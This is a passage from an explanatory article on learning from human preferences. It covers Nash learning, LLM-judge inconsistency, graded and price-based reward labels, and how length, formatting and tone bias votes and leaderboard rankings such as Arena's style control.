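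*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a remedy that does without scores. It treats training as a game between two chat models, each trying to write replies that voters prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mix of replies that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time. In the poem example, the model would always give the blunt reply. If three replies beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model would give each a third of the time.

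The limits of 40% and 16% given earlier are the case $s = 5$ of more general bounds on distortion, shown here in approximate form for large $s$:

| Method | Training may move the model any distance | Model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per user | at least $s/2$ | at least $s/2$ |
| Nash learning | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | between $s$ and $s^2/4$ | grows at least exponentially with $s$ |

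Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee available. Its equilibrium wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the model that would be best for users, which a model of very low average value couldn't do.

RLHF does so much worse in the last column because its scores can depend on comparisons with a reply that the model will hardly ever write. Suppose 97% of users value reply $Z$ at 1, $X$ at 0.2 and $Y$ at 0, while the other 3% value only $Y$, at 1. With $s = 5$, $X$ would get 71% of the votes against $Y$. But if nearly all the votes are on comparisons with $Z$, $Y$ gets the higher score. It wins 3.6% of the time against $Z$, because the 3% almost always vote for it, while $X$ wins 3.2%. If the starting model almost never writes $Z$ and the trained model has to stay close to it, RLHF favours $Y$ over $X$, and users get an average value of 0.03 instead of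 0.19.

Leaderboards could have a similar problem. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, since the choice of pairs can affect a Bradley–Terry ranking. Arena reweights frequently shown pairs, which may reduce this effect.

However, Nash learning doesn't recover strength of preference. When the only options are the two replies about the grant, no mix does better than always giving the shorter one, so Nash learning makes the same mistake as RLHF. It is also hard to carry out. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible source of instability in a simple version where the model plays against itself, and proposed a more stable algorithm. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly optimize a win rate, including RLHF and Nash learning, performed worse in practice than theory suggested they could. The success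 of the optimization predicted the results better than the choice among these objectives did.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

LLM judges allow a direct test of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions because they can compare every pair of models on every prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* with 20 models and the prompts from AlpacaEval. They used GPT-4-Turbo as their main judge and showed it each pair of replies in both orders to offset its bias towards one position.

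They measured inconsistency in two ways. The first was the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models broke transitivity, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For GPT-4-Turbo, this share ranged from 4% to 8% and was highest when all three models were closely matched. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. The second measure detects milder violations. They added the log-odds from the judge's probabilities for two of the three pairs to predict the probability for the third, then calculated how far this prediction was from the judge's actual probability.

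Position bias explains part of the inconsistency. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes inconsistent even on prompts where the order of the replies didn't affect its choices.

When the results were averaged over all prompts, the circles disappeared, but the milder violations remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

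Discrepancies of a few points can reorder closely matched models. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of them had the same rank in every resulting list. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two lists.

A ranking can depend on the baseline even if every voter is consistent. In the poem example, when the vague reply is the baseline, the gentle reply wins 100% of votes and the blunt reply wins 60%, so the gentle reply ranks first. When the blunt reply is the baseline, the gentle reply wins only 40% and ranks below the blunt reply.

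Xu and colleagues' solution is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. With both methods corrected for reply length, the tournament raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. It also raised Kendall's correlation, a stricter measure that counts the pairs two rankings put in the same order, from 82.1% to 86.3%. A full round robin requires many match-ups, so they also tested a tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its estimated level. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about 5 match-ups instead of 20, and the rankings were nearly as good.

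These gains are modest and come from two older judges. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so current judges may do better still. The round robin removes the dependence on a single baseline, but the ranking still depends on which models are in the pool. When every pair of models is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by average win rate, which is the Borda count again. Adding a few weak models that one contender beats especially often could therefore change which model comes first.

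## Asking people how much better a reply is

If votes don't reveal how strongly raters prefer a reply, a developer can ask them. Raters can choose a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", or say how much they would pay to get the better reply. Grades are easy to collect, but they don't show whether one "much better" is worth two of "slightly better" or twenty. Prices have a unit, so a developer can add them up, but only under strong assumptions about money and the raters.

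### Graded labels in reward models

Meta collected grades on a large scale for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models. Its raters marked the better of two replies as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used these grades in its reward model, by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

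Without a margin, the loss is already down to 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 points higher. With a margin of 3, the same lead gives a loss of 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It then checked how often the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that raters had preferred:

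| Margin | Significantly better pairs | Negligibly better or unsure pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin raised overall accuracy by half a point. But accuracy only measures which reply gets the higher score, so it would miss most of the benefit if the model had learned how much better one reply is than the other. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

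NVIDIA used the grades differently. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so training on a "much better" pair is roughly like showing it to the model three times. The scaled loss gives strong preferences more influence without requiring any particular gap between the scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank a good reply above a worse one, the scaled loss scored 92.7, while the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained chat models with the DPO versions of the three losses. Those models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with uncertainty of almost 3 points either way.

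Meta had already dropped the margin by then. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers still reduce graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected", and there is no standard way to use the strength of a preference.

### Learning the spacing between grades

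Both losses depend on numbers that a developer picks by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learned the spacing from the labels. They assume that a rater perceives the score difference $s$ with some random error and chooses a grade according to where the result falls between a series of cut points $\zeta_k$:

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

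If the cut point for "much better" is 2 and the true difference is also 2, half of raters will choose "much better". Training adjusts the cut points and the reward model together.

The approach with learned cut points had the best average RewardBench score in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. The scaled loss scored best in two of the others, and a method that turns grades into probabilities scored best in the last. Learned cut points were clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On held-out pairs, the model came within one grade of the human label 72.5% of the time. The best of the older methods did so 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers fitted cut points to its scores. Shifting every label by one grade hardly affected the RewardBench results, because the cut points shifted too. But the model has only one set of cut points, so it can't adjust when one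 rater is more generous than another.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another method, in which the reward model produces a probability for each rating that a reply might deserve, rather than a single number per reply.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) returned to margins but added a learned scale for each prompt, since judgments may be noisier on some prompts than on others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to compare its replies with those of a DPO-trained version. The version trained with margins alone won 58% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 55% on another set of 800. The full method, which also corrects for reply length, won 68% and 65%, but SimPO, which corrects for length and ignores grades, won 61% and 59%. Without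 the prompt scale, the full method did no better than SimPO overall, so the grades seem to help mainly because the researchers used them to fit that scale.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the preferred model, asked raters for their willingness to pay. Each rater saw a prompt with two replies, ranked the better one first, and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

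Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs from Arena and HH. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. One high value, 6.34, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures when the other reply was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while a low value, 0.13, was for a somewhat more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family".

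A reward model trained on these labels tries to make the score difference equal the price $w$. For a better reply $y'$ and a worse reply $y$, it minimises

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum also derived a version of DPO, called CDPO (the C is for "cardinal"):

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - w\right)^2$$

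CDPO replaces the fixed target in IPO's squared loss with the price the rater would pay for the better reply. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1. If the rater would pay 0.1 units to fix a typo, CDPO aims to make the corrected reply 52% likely to be chosen over the original. If the rater would pay 3 units to correct a drug dose, the target is 95%.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that a reward model trained on enough accurate prices leads to the most preferred model. To prove this, they assumed that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person naming the price.

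### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment tested whether prices for individual replies predict which of two models people prefer overall. Whitfill and Slocum used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could compare the models as a whole. Raters chose and priced the better reply to each prompt, and also said which model they preferred overall. CDPO and DPO then used the labels for the individual prompts to set the weight on each model.

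Unlike DPO, CDPO uses the size of each improvement. Over 401 cases, it gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, or 12%. In those cases, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some raters had no preference between the models.

This is the clearest evidence for prices, but the algorithms only adjusted a mixture of two existing models, which is much simpler than training a chat model. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several experimental setups and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

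The second experiment used real training but simulated preferences, with a reward model supplying the "true" value of every reply. DPO's training data showed only which reply in each pair had the higher value, while CDPO's also included the exact difference. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data, but that conclusion depends on having exact values, which human raters can't provide.

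In the third experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference was and classified it as mainly about substance or mainly about style.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
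| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on more consequential differences and worse on style, as one would expect if raters put low prices on style. But both methods were close to chance overall, and worse than chance on differences of substance. Both also scored very low on Arena-Hard, where CDPO won about 59 battles in 1,000, 55% more than DPO's 38.

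CDPO's price-weighted score also varied with $\beta$, from 28.2% to 75.6% across three settings, although it was always higher than DPO's. The paper gives no error margins for this experiment. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that accurate prices would help, but weak evidence that these prices produced a better chat model.

### What a stated price measures

The study's raters named hypothetical prices and didn't have to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real prices. If raters doubled every price, the ranking of models would stay the same, but they may exaggerate more for some improvements than for others. For example, a rater might offer $50 for safer medical advice because it feels like the responsible answer and they won't have to pay.

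A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. A surgeon might offer $20 for an improvement that a student values just as highly but prices at $2. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each rater's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This puts the surgeon and the student on a similar scale, but it erases any real difference in how much they care.

Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation can undo the common unit that prices were meant to provide. Suppose one rater prices only medical replies, with a standard deviation of $20, and another prices only cover letters, with a standard deviation of $1. After rescaling, a $20 improvement in medical advice counts the same as a $1 improvement in a letter. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division on the grounds that multiplying all values by a constant doesn't change which model is best.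 That is true for one person's values, but here each rater's prices are divided by a different constant, and each training pair has only one rater. The problem is much smaller if every rater gets a similar mix of prompts.

If a rater misses an error, neither their vote nor their price will reflect it. Raters' priorities may also differ from those of the developer, whose preferences the theorem is about. The developer could state its own priorities as weights in a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, but it would have to choose the weights itself.

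### How well people agree on strength

Whitfill and Slocum's raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small separate set of pairs. In a larger study of agreement, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. Each person picked the better screen and said whether it was "better" or "much better".

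Agreement was low even on the winner. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Strength judgments were noisy too, and kappa for the exact four-way label was 0.11. But that figure treats "better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement, even when both people chose the same screen. A related measure that gives partial credit for nearby answers was 0.27 on the four-way scale, about the same as agreement on the winner alone.

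Much of the noise came from people using different thresholds for a strong preference. One participant chose "much better" for one of the 600 pairs, and another chose it for 562. Even so, strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weak ones. Taste in app screens probably varies more than judgments of factual answers, so the exact figures may not apply to chat.

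Chat data show similar problems. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between raters was 0.49 for the raw labels, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs that still had wide disagreement or no clear winner. The 0.88 figure describes the cleaned dataset but greatly overstates how well raters agree, because the cleaning removed much of the disagreement.

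Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), found that raters from one company tended to choose "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The companies may have trained their raters differently, but the two groups also worked on different prompts, so the replies one group compared may have differed less in quality. Raters also use absolute scores differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of a rater's scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

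People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs of chat replies again after three days. They chose the same side for 34 of the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better", and for 17 of the 29 marked "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the interface study's result. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. This treats the grade as a sign of how reliable a choice is, so nobody has to decide how large a difference "much better" represents.

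### More information from each label

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the reply. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss then uses 0.75 as the label instead of 1. The number represents a share of people, not an amount of value.

Asking people how much better a reply is reduces noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A. With binary labels, each rater contributes a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. If raters can also answer "the same", which counts as 0.5, they could produce the same average by choosing A 60% of the time and "the same" 40% of the time. The variance is then 0.06, so estimating the average takes fewer labels.

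Liu and colleagues tested this on two small models with labels simulated from a stronger reward model. Using five grades instead of two raised accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs came from outside the training data, from 76.7% to 81.0% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. The simulated raters were unbiased by design. Real raters would have to guess how many other people share their preference, which may be harder than choosing the better reply.

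Liu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and unbiased raters, graded and binary labels lead to the same reward model. Such grades are a faster way to learn how many people prefer a reply, but they don't record how much better it is.

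## How length, formatting and tone sway votes

Votes, grades and prices all depend on what people notice, and a reply's length, bold headings and warm opening are easier to notice than a wrong date in the fourth paragraph. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how closely length and winning can go together. On Scale's leaderboard, which collects votes inside a chat app, a reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.)

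### Why longer replies win

When a user asks how to deal with stress, the longer of two replies may win because it has three more useful suggestions, which is a sound reason to prefer it. But it may win only because repeating the same suggestions in more words makes it look more thorough, in which case voters are rewarding padding. Long replies would also win often if the strongest models happened to be wordy, even if no voter cared about length.

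To test whether model strength fully explains why longer replies win more votes, researchers can check whether the same model wins more often, across many prompts, when it writes more than usual. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) does this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. After adjustment for the models, formatting and vocabulary, a reply one standard deviation longer still had 8% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, the longer reply would win about 52% of the time, so model strength explains much of the advantage of longer replies but not all of it.

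Telling real content from the look of thoroughness is harder. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, assume that the quality a judge sees in a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y|x) \propto D(y|x) + H(y|x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is how acceptable the reply is regardless of its length, such as whether it is correct, consistent and polite. Information mass, $H$, is how much information the reply contains. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt. Repeating a sentence adds length but hardly any entropy, while a new fact adds both.

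In one study, GPT-4 wrote replies in several styles and then judged them against its own ordinary replies. Tripling a reply's length by pasting it three times lowered its win rate below 50%. Replies full of broad, unrelated details also lost most of the time. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed replies beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for relevance, logic and detail raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary replies from 50% to 70%.

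Length alone, then, didn't win this judge's vote. But a detailed reply both contains more and looks more thorough, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the judge rewarded. Entropy also doesn't distinguish true details from false ones, since an invented statistic is at least as hard to predict as a real one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images leaned towards the more informative answer even when it was wrong. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, their accuracy fell to just above chance.

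### Factual errors against short answers

Planting faults in replies is a direct way to find out what judges care about. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways, with and without errors, at about 100 words and about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Two LLM judges, crowd workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree compared the answers, and Wu and Aji calculated Elo ratings from the results. The table shows by how many points each fault lowered an answer's rating relative to a correct answer of about 100 words.

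| Fault | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The crowd workers penalised brevity nearly twice as much as major errors. Their ratings imply that the longer answer with major errors would beat the short correct one 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. The LLM judges penalised major errors more than brevity, but still rated longer answers with several minor errors above short correct ones.

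Some of the penalty for brevity is fair, because an answer half as long probably leaves out useful advice, and the LLM judges had instructions to consider the level of detail. The expert figures come from only 200 comparisons. The crowd workers agreed with the experts barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08), so many of them may have skimmed. Skimming would explain the result fairly well, since it is easier to notice an answer's length than a factual error without reading closely.

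To study what LLM judges prioritize, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked four judges to score replies on five criteria and give an overall verdict. The style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence that judges prioritize style than it seems, because a judge that forms one general impression of a reply may repeat it in every score.

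Better evidence comes from edits that changed one thing at a time. Feuer and colleagues altered all of one model's replies and measured how far its score fell with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Getting one important fact wrong in each reply lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the replies as far as possible lowered it by 63%, even though the compressing model was told to keep every factual claim. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge may have missed many of the wrong facts, rather than noticing them and giving them little weight, but either way the errors had little effect on the win rate.

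These results come from judges that developers have since replaced. More recently, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in five languages, compared the judges' preference for longer replies with that of human raters. GPT-4o mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. On average, the judges favoured them by 4.7 points more. The bias depends heavily on the judge, so a developer has to test the one it uses.

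### What people reward

These effects look weaker in recent human votes than in the Scale figures. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred replies in a set of human comparisons were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. But even a slight skew can matter in training, because RLHF amplifies it (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

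The French votes allow a closer look at formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much the odds of winning rise when a reply has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
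| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because these features occur together. A long reply usually has more lists, headers and bold text than a short one, so an estimate based only on lists also includes the effects of the other features. In the last column, the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero.

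Bold text is still associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into about 53 to 47. The association was much weaker in conversations that had gone on for several turns before the vote. This could be because bold text mainly affects people at first glance, but users choose whether to continue, so longer and shorter conversations may also differ in other ways.

Varied vocabulary had a larger association with votes than bold text did, at 16.8%, and the association hardly depended on the number of turns. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so long replies aren't at a disadvantage. A reader has to read a reply to notice its vocabulary, and varied wording may just be better writing.

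### Style control step by step

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced Arena's method for removing such effects. The site's operators had noticed that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above models that many users considered stronger. The method adds style to the Bradley–Terry model as if it were another competitor.

1. For every vote, count the tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages and lists in both replies. (Markdown is the simple markup that chat models use for formatting.)
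2. For each feature $f$, calculate the relative difference $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and replies of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Then rescale the differences so that the features are comparable, which gives $z_1$ to $z_4$.
3. Fit the model scores $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ to the votes together, using

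$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

4. Convert the $\beta$ values to ratings and ignore the style terms. When two replies match on all four features, every $z_k$ is zero before rescaling, so the adjusted ratings predict who would win if the measured style were equal.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its length because no model is always the wordier one. If A beats B more often on the prompts where A's reply is longer, and the same holds for hundreds of other pairs, length gets a positive coefficient. LMSYS published the following coefficients:

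| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Of the style features in the regression, length has by far the largest effect on votes. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, a reply one standard deviation longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning, so it would win 56% of the time between equally strong models. One standard deviation more bold text would raise the chance only to 50.5%. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because lists then stand in for length.

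Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 Elo points, and A's replies are typically one standard deviation longer. Length accounts for about 43 of those points. Adjusting for length leaves a lead of 27 points, or a 54% win rate.

The changes in rank in 2024 were large for some models and zero for others:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
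| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

In the French data, length matters less than bold text or vocabulary. The two sets of coefficients aren't directly comparable, since Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences instead of relative ones and included more features that overlap with length. The voters and models also differed. Each site therefore has to estimate its own coefficients.

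### Tone, emojis and waiting time

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emotional style. It counted the emojis in each reply and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive replies, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, whose replies are more subdued.

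Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral replies lost to every tone except plain negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. Arena attributes this to some users asking the model to insult them as a joke, then voting for the model that plays along. The right tone depends on the request, so a single coefficient for each tone describes only its average effect.

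Scale's leaderboard adjusts for length, Markdown and the time each reply takes to load. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to write long replies, from 5th to 10th place. Controlling for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text through the interface Scale used and voters had apparently penalised it for that.

Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thinking. The operators of Compar:IA worry that slow replies will instead lose votes, but *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) lists this only as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

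Slow replies may also win in Scale's data because they are better. Models that reason before they answer take longer, and Scale found that extended reasoning helped on difficult prompts. If that explains the wins, controlling for loading time removes a real advantage. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th, and the leaderboard can't show how much of that drop came from removing a real difference in quality.

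### If both replies were equally long

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that compares models with a fixed opponent on 805 prompts, had a worse problem with length than Arena did. Its judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and developers could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated a counterfactual: what would the win rate be if the model's replies were as long as the opponent's? For a model $m$, an opponent $b$ and a prompt $x$, they predict the judge's preference with

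$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the overall strength of each side. The middle term is the effect of length. Its tanh function flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three counts as 0.995, and a reply that is already very long gains almost nothing by growing longer still. The last term allows for the difficulty of the prompt, $\gamma_x$, because the opponent may be unusually good at, say, coding. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

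GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard replies was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose replies were little more than half as long as its opponent's, from 15.8% to 30.2%.

Unlike Arena's method, this one estimates a separate length effect for every model, so a developer could cheat by cutting replies short on the prompts that its model handles badly. The regression would attribute those losses to length, and the correction would remove them. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on $\phi_m$ so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength first.

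The correction raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase that fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, so it included any preference its voters had for length. The better match suggests that the correction removed the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeded people's. It doesn't show that the corrected scores measure quality without any influence of length.

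Hu and colleagues propose a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that compares each of a model's replies with an opponent's reply from the same length range, instead of using a regression to predict the result at equal length. This avoids the regression's assumptions, but a model that is always too brief is then compared only with brief replies and isn't penalized for leaving things out.

### Padding and useful detail

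These leaderboards all collected votes on whatever the models wrote, without varying length while keeping the content the same, so a length coefficient covers everything that tends to come with length. If voters cared only about the number of useful suggestions, and each suggestion took 40 words, length would predict their votes very well. The regression would give length a large coefficient, and the adjusted ranking would penalise the most helpful model.

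LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a reply that works through its steps is longer and may also be more accurate. The length coefficient then includes part of the effect of accuracy. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Such a trial would show voters the same content in different lengths or formats, much as Feuer and colleagues did with their edits for an LLM judge.

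The correction can also remove too little, because it covers only features someone has counted. Arena's original four features didn't include vocabulary or tone. Termignon and colleagues suspect that confident and conversational replies win votes over cautious ones with equally good information. None of these controls measures whether a reply agrees with the user's opinions.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared raw and adjusted rankings with external benchmarks to see whether the adjusted one was better or merely different. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the benchmark comparison did not show that the adjusted ranking was a clearer measure of capability than the raw one. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side so that readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

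### When style is part of quality

These methods subtract some of what the user asked for. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and a wedding toast is mostly style. A person who has just lost a job may need a warm reply more than a complete one. Style is a bias when it makes a voter believe something false about the content, such as that a reply is better researched than it is. If the voter would still prefer the reply after checking every claim in it, its style is part of its quality.

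Researchers can misclassify substantive qualities of a reply as surface features. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical replies by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the replies on separate criteria. "Surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. However, these features included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and a doctor may have a good medical reason to prefer the more complete answer. Preference still did not guarantee accuracy, since the model these clinicians preferred most received failing accuracy scores in 18.4% of ratings.

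Which ranking to use therefore depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model for its customers to chat with may want the raw ranking, because its customers will see the formatting too. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that will strip the formatting and feed the replies into other software.

### When the ranking hardly changes

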